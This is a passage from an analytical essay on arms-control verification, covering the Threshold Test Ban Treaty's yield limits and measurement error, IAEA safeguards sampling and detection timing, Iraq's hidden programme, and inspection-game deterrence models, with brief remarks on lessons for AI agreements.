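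The effect of one significant quantity also depends on who holds it. Eight kilograms of plutonium could give a government its first bomb but would add almost nothing to an arsenal of thousands of warheads.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union barred underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its purpose was to stop both sides from testing new warheads of very high yield. Some critics thought the limit too lax, but Ifft, deputy to the chief American negotiator, points out that it did constrain both countries. Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests with reported yields above 150 kilotons, and the United States at least 13.

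The two governments reached this number by bargaining, with some allowance for error. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, the original idea was to cap the seismic signal at magnitude 4.75. The Soviet side proposed a cap on yield instead. Advisers to Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, objected that a bomb can explode with up to 25 per cent more force than its designers intend. A cap on the signal would have avoided the need to convert magnitude to yield, which later caused most of the trouble. But it would have been unequal, because rock at the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so the same magnitude would have meant a smaller Soviet bomb.

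American officials considered limits between 100 and 200 kilotons. President Nixon mentioned 100 at the Moscow summit, but Kissinger thought Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would find this too low. Kissinger later pushed for 150. Schlesinger said afterwards that the higher number gave the United States "a margin of error".

Both sides also agreed in writing to tolerate some breaches. The Soviet Union first suggested an understanding about mistakes in the spring of 1974, and the two governments worked out the text over the next two years. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* gives it in full. Because nobody could predict yields exactly, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Each breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about it. The United States added that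 it would review every breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

The tolerance was fairly safe because breaches had to be both small and few, although the understanding doesn't specify how large a "slight" breach may be or how anyone would know that it was unintended. A government could plan two tests a year at 170 kilotons and describe both as accidents, but it would gain little, since the treaty was aimed at much larger weapons, and two accidents every year would look suspicious.

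The understanding covered only bombs that exploded with more force than their designers had planned. It did not address the possibility that instruments would overestimate a bomb's force and give a reading above 150 kilotons for a test within the limit.

### Measurement error and false accusations

American seismologists estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. In the 1980s the Defense Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning the true yield had a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. In 1987 an official told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. That figure was within the range, but citing it made cheating sound much easier than it was. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40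 of being measured at 150 or below.

A cheater, however, doesn't need a reading below 150. It only needs one low enough that nobody can credibly accuse it. Let $Y$ be the true yield and $R$ the reading, and suppose that errors are lognormal:

$$\ln R = \ln Y + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 2}{1.96} \approx 0.354.$$

Suppose that the United States wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of falsely accusing the Soviet Union over a test of exactly 150 kilotons. It should then make an accusation only when the reading exceeds

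$$A = 150\,e^{1.645\,\sigma} \approx 268 \text{ kilotons}.$$

A 300-kiloton test, twice the legal limit, exceeds this line with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 300 - \ln 268}{0.354}\right) \approx 0.62,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The cheater escapes accusation 38 per cent of the time, which is far more than one time in 40 but still a poor bet for a government that wants to keep its cheating secret. It also can't choose the direction of a random error. As Senator Daniel Moynihan pointed out at a hearing, a 300-kiloton test might show up as 450. On these assumptions, the reading would be at least that high about one time in eight.

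Better measurement changes the odds a great deal. The same calculation for three levels of uncertainty gives:

| Uncertainty (95% range) | Accuse above | Chance of flagging 200 kt | Chance of flagging 300 kt | Smallest test with a 95% chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 268 kt | 20% | 62% | 480 kt |
| Factor of 1.5 | 211 kt | 40% | 96% | 296 kt |
| Factor of 1.3 | 187 kt | 69% | over 99.9% | 233 kt |

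The Office of Technology Assessment's own figures for the first column of results are almost the same, at 269, 212 and 187 kilotons. The normal curve is only a rough guide to very rare errors, so the "over 99.9%" means little more than "almost certainly".

The 5 per cent chance of a false accusation applies to each test, and a country may conduct many. If the Soviet Union held twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the measurement errors were independent, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 64 per cent. With factor-of-two uncertainty, holding that chance to 5 per cent would mean accusing only when an estimate exceeded about 404 kilotons, and monitors would flag only 20 per cent of 300-kiloton tests. If the uncertainty were a factor of 1.3, the threshold would be about 218 kilotons, and monitors would flag 99 per cent of 300-kiloton tests. Without good measurement, a regime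 that observes many events has to accept either frequent false accusations or very large undetected breaches.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. That threshold is suitable if yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of 1.3. If they are uncertain by a factor of two, a permitted 150-kiloton test would produce a reading above the threshold more than a quarter of the time.

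How much a cheater can gain from measurement error depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random errors vary from test to test, so each additional illegal test is another chance to be caught. But if seismologists systematically underestimated every explosion at a site by half, a government that knew this could test at 300 kilotons for years and always appear to be at 150. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that three tests at 300 kilotons would have only about one chance in 64,000 of all being measured at 150 or less. This calculation treats the errors as independent, yet the office said in the same report that most of the uncertainty at the Soviet site was systematic. If three-quarters of the variance were common to all tests, the chance would be about 1 in 180, which is still small but much less reassuring. The cheater would also have to know which way the error ran.

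Calibration reduces the systematic error in seismic yield estimates. One side sets off explosions of known yield at its test site, and the other compares those yields with its seismic readings. A more intrusive technique, CORRTEX, measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole near the bomb, which gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. Foreign technicians have to be present at every test measured with CORRTEX, and it can't measure a secret test somewhere else. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could become about as accurate as CORRTEX if the site was calibrated and analysts used newer methods.

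### The dispute over Soviet yields

American analysts had derived their formula for yield mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. The colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbed less, so the waves most used for estimating yield were about twice as large there for explosions of the same size. Without a correction, the Nevada formula overestimated the yield of Soviet tests, and analysts disagreed for years about how large the correction should be.

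Critics saw the correction as an excuse. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the Carter White House ordered a new method in 1977 that roughly halved the estimates of Soviet yields, and within a year the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests. The paper's best argument was that a geological correction applies equally to every test at one site, so it cannot explain a change between them. By this reasoning, either the later tests were about 300 kilotons or the earlier ones were below 75. The paper found the second possibility incredible, because it meant Moscow had tested at less than half the permitted yield for almost three years.

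This is good evidence that the tests grew, but it doesn't show that they grew past 150 kilotons. That conclusion depends on a guess about how the Soviet Union would behave. British seismologists made a larger allowance for the geology and got lower yields, and Ifft reports that the Americans eventually accepted the British estimates as more accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the readings for both countries' tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions could have had central estimates above the limit, and the same methods put roughly as many American tests above it. Ifft says we still don't know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident.

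So the public accusations described earlier, which Reagan made and his successor withdrew, rested on readings that could support either side. To reduce this ambiguity, the treaty required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because of doubts that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Both countries observed the limit for years without the data that would have helped them monitor it.

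The American standard of accuracy also changed. In 1974 officials considered a factor of two adequate. When CORRTEX became available, the standard became a factor of 1.3, and many people suspected that officials had chosen that figure because CORRTEX could meet it. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the required accuracy should depend on how much harm a violation could do, not on which instrument a government prefers.

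In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, the Soviets in Nevada in August and the Americans in Kazakhstan in September. Both were satisfied with the results. They agreed on a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

### Venting under the 1963 test ban

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests only if they caused no "radioactive debris" to be present outside the testing country. It set no minimum amount. Some tests leaked radioactive gas or particles through the ground, and sensitive detectors could pick up traces across a border. The Soviet Union held that the rule covered only particles, while the United States held that it covered gases too.

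When American aircraft and ground stations detected debris from a Soviet test in January 1965, the United States raised it at the level of the Secretary of State, and the Soviet ambassador denied that anything had crossed the border. Later incidents went much the same way, with less and less publicity. In 1967 the Soviet government asked Washington to stop raising them, because opponents could use the complaints to undermine the treaty. In December 1971 an American diplomat told a British colleague about an "existing gentlemen's agreement" not to publicize venting. He said the United States did not protest every case, though there had been six in the previous year. The National Security Archive thinks he may have meant a habit that had developed since the mid-1960s rather than an explicit deal.

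This tolerance made sense for arms control, because a leak of radioactive gas gave the tester no military advantage and the treaty had already moved the two countries' tests underground. But for people living downwind, a leak was the harm the treaty was supposed to prevent. Whether a breach is minor depends on which purpose of the rule one cares about. Here, two governments decided that privately, in a way that also protected their own test programmes from criticism.

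The American record improved after a test called Baneberry sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high in December 1970. Canada detected particles from the cloud, and the story made front pages. The United States suspended underground testing for six months and worked hard on containment. The Soviet government faced little public pressure and put no major resources into preventing leaks. Its tests were still venting regularly in the 1970s, and the United States kept protesting in private into the mid-1980s. The contrast suggests that secrecy removed much of the incentive to improve, although the two countries differed in many other ways.

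The Heritage Foundation argued that American silence about venting had convinced the Soviet Union that the United States would not insist on compliance, and so encouraged Soviet tests above 150 kilotons. But nobody has established that the Soviet Union broke the 150-kiloton limit. Venting is therefore poor evidence that tolerating breaches of one treaty encourages breaches of another, though it is better evidence that tolerance can weaken the rule to which it applies.

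### Safety margins and a second line

A safety margin is the distance between the limit and the point at which serious harm begins. Suppose that the harm begins at 300 kilotons, and that monitors want at most a 5 per cent chance of accusing someone who tests exactly at the limit and at most a 5 per cent chance of missing a 300-kiloton test. The highest limit that allows both is

$$L = 300\,e^{-3.29\,\sigma}.$$

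If the uncertainty is a factor of two, $L$ is about 94 kilotons. It rises to 152 with a factor of 1.5 and to 193 with a factor of 1.3. Better instruments therefore let negotiators permit more activity at the same level of safety, which may help persuade a reluctant government to accept the instruments.

Parties also need their own margins below the limit. If a bomb can exceed its design yield by 25 per cent, its owner has to design it for 120 kilotons to be sure of staying within 150. If the limit already includes a generous margin and the parties treat occasional breaches as carrying no penalty, some of that margin is lost. For the same reason, the Office of Technology Assessment advised against setting a limit just below a yield at which especially important tests become possible.

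A two-level limit adds a lower threshold above which a party must report its activity or accept closer monitoring. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, and its 1990 protocol added monitoring below that limit. Each side had to give advance notice of its tests. The other side could inspect the site if the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, and could use the cable method if it was above 50 kilotons.

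The lower lines make a large violation much harder to disguise. Suppose a government wants to test a 300-kiloton bomb. If it announces a yield of 140 kilotons, foreign technicians can measure the explosion from close by. If it announces 30 kilotons to keep them away, distant seismometers will record an explosion ten times larger than announced, which even factor-of-two uncertainty can't explain. The lower lines do less against a small violation, such as a test at 160 kilotons, because the cable method also has an error of up to 30 per cent. Rules for AI that set their thresholds in computing power could use the same structure.

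The extra line costs money and creates new ways to break the rules. Parties have to report and inspect many legal activities, and some parties will file late or make mistakes. Monitors need to treat such lapses lightly, unless a party repeatedly fails to report activities near the upper limit.

### When small breaches add up

A long series of breaches can matter even if each is too small to justify an accusation, and monitors can often detect it by averaging their measurements. Suppose a country conducts twenty tests at 180 kilotons, and seismologists measure them with independent errors of a factor of 1.5. Each test has only a 22 per cent chance of reading above the 211-kiloton line from the table. But the geometric mean of the twenty readings would exceed 162 kilotons about 99 per cent of the time, compared with only 5 per cent if all the tests had been at 150 kilotons.

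Averaging across tests doesn't remove a systematic error, so it works well only at a calibrated site. It can also hide a single large violation among many small tests. Monitors therefore need one threshold for individual events and another for the average.

Ten tests at 160 kilotons don't give a country a proven 1.6-megaton warhead, although they may teach its designers something. But plutonium can be stored, so a government that secretly removes 1 kg a year will have the significant quantity of 8 kg after eight years, without coming near it in any one year. For materials like this, a limit on each year's discrepancy is not enough, and inspectors also have to keep a running total.

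## Detecting a violation in time

Monitoring usually starts with a declaration, because inspectors can only keep a running total of plutonium that somebody has reported. Inspectors count what a party has declared, check a sample of it and visit the sites, while governments add what their own intelligence services have found. Someone then has to judge whether the party broke the rules. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls this political judgement verification and distinguishes it from monitoring, which gathers the information.

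### Declarations and accounts

A declaration gives inspectors a baseline, without which they could hardly tell how many missiles a country had removed. It also makes some violations easy to recognise. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required a unique identifier on every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. An unregistered missile would have been strong evidence of a violation. But inspectors can't find undeclared items by checking the declared ones, and Ifft ranks finding undeclared items among the hardest tasks in verification, especially when they are small.

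Counting missiles is fairly easy, but nuclear material often moves through a plant as liquid or powder. Its operators calculate

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock},$$

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If every measurement were perfect and nobody had removed anything, it would be zero. Since measurements always contain some error, inspectors typically treat the figure as significant only when it exceeds two or three standard deviations.

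At a large plant, the error in the plutonium accounts can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, put the usual discrepancy at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. The largest commercial plants can handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the discrepancy would be 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. For inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation of the error would have to be about 2.2 kg, less than 0.03 per cent of the throughput. Closing the accounts every month helps against a sudden theft, because less material passes through between counts, but it helps less against a theft spread over the year. Because accounts alone aren't reliable enough,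 inspectors at such plants also use seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every item in a store, so they choose some at random. Suppose they check $n$ of $N$ items. Each falsified item then has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of escaping. If there are $d$ falsified items, the chance that all of them escape is about $(1 - n/N)^d$. Setting this equal to $\beta$, the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives

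$$n \approx N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right).$$

The number $d$ depends on how much a cheater needs and how much each item holds. For example, if a store has 1,000 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, a government that wants 8 kg has to empty ten. The middle row below gives the number of cans inspectors would have to check.

| Falsified items out of 1,000 | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 20% |
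|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 500 | 200 |
| 10 | 206 | 67 | 22 |
| 100 | 23 | 7 | 2 |

The IAEA uses these three detection probabilities as its high, medium and low levels of verification. Its formula rounds fractions up, so it gives 23 checks where the table has 22. Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent takes about three times as much work.

Spreading a theft over many cans can help a cheater, although the bottom row makes it look like a mistake. If someone takes a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans, no can is left empty, and a simple radiation detector may not notice the difference. The IAEA therefore plans separately for items missing nearly all, part or only a little of their material. It checks many items with quick methods and a few with slow, precise ones.

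The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified item they check. If their instrument detects only 70 per cent of them, 206 checks give a 79 per cent chance of detection instead of 90. The number of checks needed also grows with the stock, because a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium however large the store is. A store of 10,000 such cans would need about 2,057 checks for a 90 per cent chance, even if inspectors recognised every falsified item.

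Repeated visits can make up for small samples, though this takes time. If inspectors visit every month and each visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the falsified cans, they have a 93 per cent chance of finding them within a year but only 49 per cent within three months.

### How soon is soon enough

The IAEA bases its timing on how long a government would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. These estimates assume that the government has already built and tested the workshops and made all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to transport the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

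An advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as guidelines rather than requirements. The table compares the conversion times in the IAEA's current glossary with the detection goals in an earlier edition, which Cochran quotes. The goals applied to countries where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity, and it could accept longer detection times elsewhere.

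| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the agency could meet its goal and still find the theft only after the parts were finished. Cochran called this puzzling and gave some historical evidence that the short conversion times are realistic. By his reconstruction, workers at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* lists, among the agency's early criteria, a 90 per cent chance of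 detecting the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and an interval between inspections no longer than the conversion time. The second criterion is hard to reconcile with a one-month goal for metal. Cochran added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency lacked money and its members resisted.

His more serious criticism was that even ten days would be too slow. The agency's staff have to write a report for its Board of Governors, which may then refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and diplomatic pressure takes longer still. Suppose all this takes 60 days. If the material takes ten days to convert, the response would come 50 days too late even if a camera detected the theft within a minute. With low-enriched uranium that takes a year to convert, the same 60-day response leaves about ten months for detection, so quarterly inspections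 would be enough.

Cochran seems to be right about separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, at least for a government that has made every other preparation. Most governments probably haven't, and if one still has to build a workshop, monitors have more time and something else to find. More frequent inspections won't solve the problem when a government has prepared. An agreement that prevents it from having such material, or at least keeps its stock too small for a bomb, would protect other countries better.

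Unannounced visits help somewhat. If a government knows that inspectors come once every 30 days, it can take the material just after they leave and finish a ten-day job before they return. If visits average one every 30 days but are equally likely on any day, there is a 29 per cent chance of one within the ten days. But there is also a 36 per cent chance of no visit in a given 30 days, whereas the fixed schedule guarantees one.

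### The weakest route

A government planning to cheat will look for the route on which it is least likely to be caught in time. The IAEA plans its inspections by working through such routes, which it calls acquisition paths. In one of its examples, a government diverts declared spent fuel, separates the plutonium at a declared plant without telling anyone, and turns it into metal at a hidden site. If monitors have an independent 30 per cent chance of catching each step in time, they have a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one. In general, the chance of catching a well-informed violator is

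$$P = \min_j \left[\,1 - \prod_s (1 - q_{js})\right],$$

where $q_{js}$ is the chance of detecting step $s$ on route $j$ in time. More steps on a route help the monitors, but an additional route can only help the violator.

Suppose monitors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion from declared stocks and a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret plant. A violator who knows this will build a secret plant, so raising the chance of catching a diversion to 99 per cent would not help catch them. If the monitors shifted some effort from declared stocks to searching for secret plants, so that the chances became 60 and 30 per cent, they would be three times as likely to catch this violator.

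The argument needs two qualifications. First, the least-watched route may also be the slowest, which gives monitors more time to discover the violation. A secret plant with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 41 per cent chance over five years. Forcing a government onto this route is therefore useful in itself. Second, the violator may misjudge which route is least watched, particularly if monitors keep some of their methods secret.

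Illicit uranium enrichment is easier to detect in a declared plant than in a secret one. After 1995, inspectors began to wipe surfaces in enrichment plants and analyse the particles, which made it much harder to produce weapons-grade uranium secretly in a declared plant. But a secret centrifuge plant needs little space or power and releases very little material. Cochran, drawing on work by Marvin Miller, concluded that such a plant remained difficult to find.

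### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections. Thorne, who led one of the later inspection teams, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Another inspector told PNNL, an American national laboratory, that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high surrounded the site and that nobody on the inspection teams knew what was happening behind them.

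The inspectors were doing the job the agency had given them. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material in peaceful use, whether declared or not. But Bytchkov and Carlson explain that in practice the agency checked whether declarations were accurate and did not try to find out whether they were complete. The agency said in its report for 1990 that inspectors had detected no sign that any country had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material. By then Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme for about a decade.

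A report of no violations is reassuring only if monitors would probably have found a violation had there been one. Suppose a government is equally likely to have a secret programme or not. If inspections would detect such a programme 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that it exists from 50 to 9 per cent. If they would detect it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability is still 47 per cent. The 1990 report was closer to the second case on undeclared sites, though a reader could easily have taken it as strong evidence that there was no secret programme.

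Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors far greater powers. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear activities and admit inspectors. The first team found wrecked buildings, many of them stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq had described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply much too large for that purpose. Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. American experts who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project studied photographs of the buildings at Tarmiya, and it became clearer that Iraq's method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic, with the discs serving as magnets.

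The second team went to a military camp to find the equipment, but Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. Intelligence later located it at another camp, and the inspectors arrived there without notice. Guards refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

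In July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so Iraq had about forty significant quantities, although it would have had to enrich the uranium before using it in a bomb. Better sampling at the declared reactors would not have revealed this material, because inspectors drew their samples from a list that never included it.

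### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete, which led in 1997 to a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it has to report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines and ore concentration plants, and give inspectors access to more places. The agency combines the inspectors' findings with satellite images, published information and reports from other governments. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

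Where it has drawn this conclusion, the agency can reduce inspections at some declared sites. This makes sense if violations are hardest to detect at undeclared sites, since the agency has a limited budget and can use what it saves to look for them. The agency also now tailors its inspections to each country, whereas it used to inspect every reactor of a given type in the same way. It analyses the country's possible routes to a bomb and sets targets, such as a required chance of detecting a diversion within a given time.

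Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, believed that inspectors with such powers would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha (*Timeline Iraq*, 2004). That is plausible for buildings a short walk from a reactor that inspectors were already visiting, but less certain for a remote site like Tarmiya, where they would first have needed a reason to go.

The protocol is also voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can refuse to sign it. Refusal may attract suspicion, but it doesn't prove a plan to cheat, because governments also refuse over cost or principle. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that at the end of 2020 the agency was applying the protocol alongside full safeguards in 131 countries and had drawn the broader conclusion for 72 of them. For the other 59, it concluded only that declared material remained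 in peaceful use.

### Intelligence without inspectors

Outside information has exposed several violations that routine inspection missed. According to Ifft, a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the Soviet Union's illegal production of anthrax became known because a leak killed people living nearby. A regime can't plan such discoveries, and they may come only after the harm has begun, as with the anthrax leak. Ifft suggests that countries make treaty violations crimes under their own law, partly because this might encourage scientists and engineers to report them.

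Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq a decade later. Inspectors left the country in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Baute writes that during those years the agency had satellite images and defectors' stories but could not visit sites to check them, and that governments took worst-case interpretations at face value. By 7 March 2003 inspectors had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. The agency's director told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme but needed more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and the American-led survey group that searched afterwards found nothing to contradict him.

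Baute had an interest in defending his own office, but the outcome supports him here. In 1991 inspectors used intelligence to decide where to look, and in 2003 they showed that much of the intelligence was mistaken. They had unusual powers in both cases but still could not prove that Iraq had nothing, so governments had to decide how much doubt to accept.

### Three inspections or seven

In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union had argued over how much doubt to accept. Both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones that distant seismic stations could not reliably tell from earthquakes. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* reported that analysts could identify some earthquakes but had no prospect of proving from seismic waves alone that an event was an explosion, which would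 require a visit to the site.

The two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union three, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Some of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, informal talks in 1962, held without an interpreter, left the Soviet side believing that the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, but he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

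Neither number came from a calculation of how many inspections would be enough. The American delegate told the ENDC, the disarmament conference in Geneva, that his government had proposed seven to move towards the Soviet position. A Soviet negotiator had already complained that if the United States could cut its earlier quota in half, the quota had never had any foundation. He had a point, but FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) described a considerable advance in seismology since 1961, which was a legitimate reason for Washington to ask for fewer inspections.

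Experts cited in the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* thought that unexplained seismic events might produce as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. To apply the sampling rule, suppose that a few of these events are secret tests, inspectors choose which events to visit at random, and they always recognise a test when they reach the site.

| Unexplained events in a year | Secret tests among them | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 find one |
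|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |

With 100 unexplained events, neither offer would have reliably caught even a series of five tests, and a 90 per cent chance of doing so would have required about 37 inspections. If better instruments had reduced the unexplained events to 20, seven inspections would have been enough to reliably catch a series of five tests, but not one isolated test. Whether seven was enough therefore depended on how many secret tests would matter militarily and what risk of missing them was tolerable. Seismologists could estimate the number of unexplained events, but they could not settle those two questions. War on the Rocks, an online strategy magazine, uses the episode as a lesson for AI agreements and describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

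The two sides never reached a compromise on inspections. In April 1963, according to the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, American and British diplomats proposed a fixed total of inspections over seven years, believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his own earlier offer, saying that inspectors would be spies. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that he compared American assurances to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Within ten days the negotiators had agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they needed no inspections, but not underground.

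Three inspections a year would have verified a ban poorly, but even a poorly verified ban might well have allowed fewer tests than the three more decades of legal underground testing that followed, when both countries could test as often as they liked. The ban's American opponents reasonably replied that the United States would probably have kept it while the Soviet Union cheated, so even a small number of secret tests could have given Moscow an advantage.

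The number of inspections may not have been the real obstacle. The two sides still disagreed about how inspectors would work and about parts of the treaty's text. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the limited treaty by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests, so they would probably have fought a complete ban even if Khrushchev had agreed to seven inspections.

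## Deterring violations and responding to them

A violator that expects no response has little reason to fear inspectors. Whether monitoring deters cheating therefore also depends on what the violator hopes to gain and what it thinks others will do if they find out.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a government gains $G$ from cheating if nobody catches it and loses $L$ if somebody does, both compared with keeping the rules. If the chance of detection is $p$, the government expects to gain $(1-p)G - pL$. Cheating does not pay when

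$$p \ge \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a violator gains 10 by going undetected and loses 30 if caught, a detection probability of 25 per cent is enough to deter the violation. If the loss is only 5, the probability must be 67 per cent. If the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 30, it must be 97 per cent.

$L$ is the violator's net loss, which may be much less than the penalty. If a government keeps the whole gain after detection and suffers a penalty $F$, then $L = F - G$, and the condition becomes $p \ge G/F$. A government that gains 10 from a weapon and faces sanctions worth 8 will build the weapon even if detection is certain.

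Deterrence is hardest when a successful violation would remove the others' power to punish it. For example, a state might secretly build a weapon so powerful that nobody dares to impose sanctions afterwards. Detecting such a violation after it has succeeded doesn't help deter it. If the others only stop the attempts they catch, $L$ is zero, and only certain detection is enough. The regime therefore needs to catch attempts before they succeed and penalize them as well as stop them.

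The condition also treats detection and punishment as one event, although they are separate. If monitors have a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation, but the violator sees only a one-in-four chance that anyone will act on the finding, the chance of punishment is 22.5 per cent, below the 25 per cent required in the first example. Raising the chance of detection to 100 per cent would only just be enough, whereas raising the chance of a response to one in two would easily deter the violator.

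### Why some violations remain

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but inspectors also make choices. Game theorists began to study those choices in the 1960s, when the superpowers were discussing arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*). In the simplest version, one party decides whether to violate a rule while an inspector decides whether to visit. A visit reduces the inspector's payoff by $k$ and always reveals and stops a violation. A missed violation reduces the inspector's payoff by $H$. Each cell lists the party's payoff first and the inspector's second.

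| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | $-L,\ -k$ | $G,\ -H$ |
| Party complies | $0,\ -k$ | $0,\ 0$ |

No fixed pair of choices is stable if a visit costs less than a missed violation. If the inspector always visits, the party complies, and then the visits are a waste of money. If the inspector stops visiting, the party violates, and the visits become worthwhile again. In equilibrium both sides act unpredictably. The inspector visits with probability $G/(G+L)$, which leaves the party indifferent between violating and complying. The party violates with a probability $q$ that leaves the inspector indifferent about visiting, so $k = qH$ and

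$$q = \frac{k}{H}.$$

If a visit costs the inspector 1 and a missed violation causes harm of 50, the party violates 2 per cent of the time, which is the ratio of the two. Doubling the penalty from 30 to 60 would leave that rate unchanged, because the inspector would respond by visiting 14 per cent of the time instead of 25. Cheaper inspections reduce violations, and so does a larger harm, since it gives the inspector more reason to visit. But a larger harm also makes each missed violation worse, so the inspector's total expected loss stays at $k$, the cost of a visit.

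Cheating can be far more common with other payoffs. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) gives an example in which the party gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector gains 1 from catching a violation, loses 2 from missing one, and loses 1 from an unnecessary visit. With these payoffs, the inspector visits two-thirds of the time and the party violates a quarter of the time.

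The model is more useful for explaining how vigilance decays than for predicting a violation rate of exactly $k/H$, because governments don't decide at random whether to break treaties. After ten quiet years, a legislature may well ask why it is still paying for inspections, and a party that foresees this has a reason to wait and see whether inspections are cut before it violates the treaty.

### A binding inspection plan

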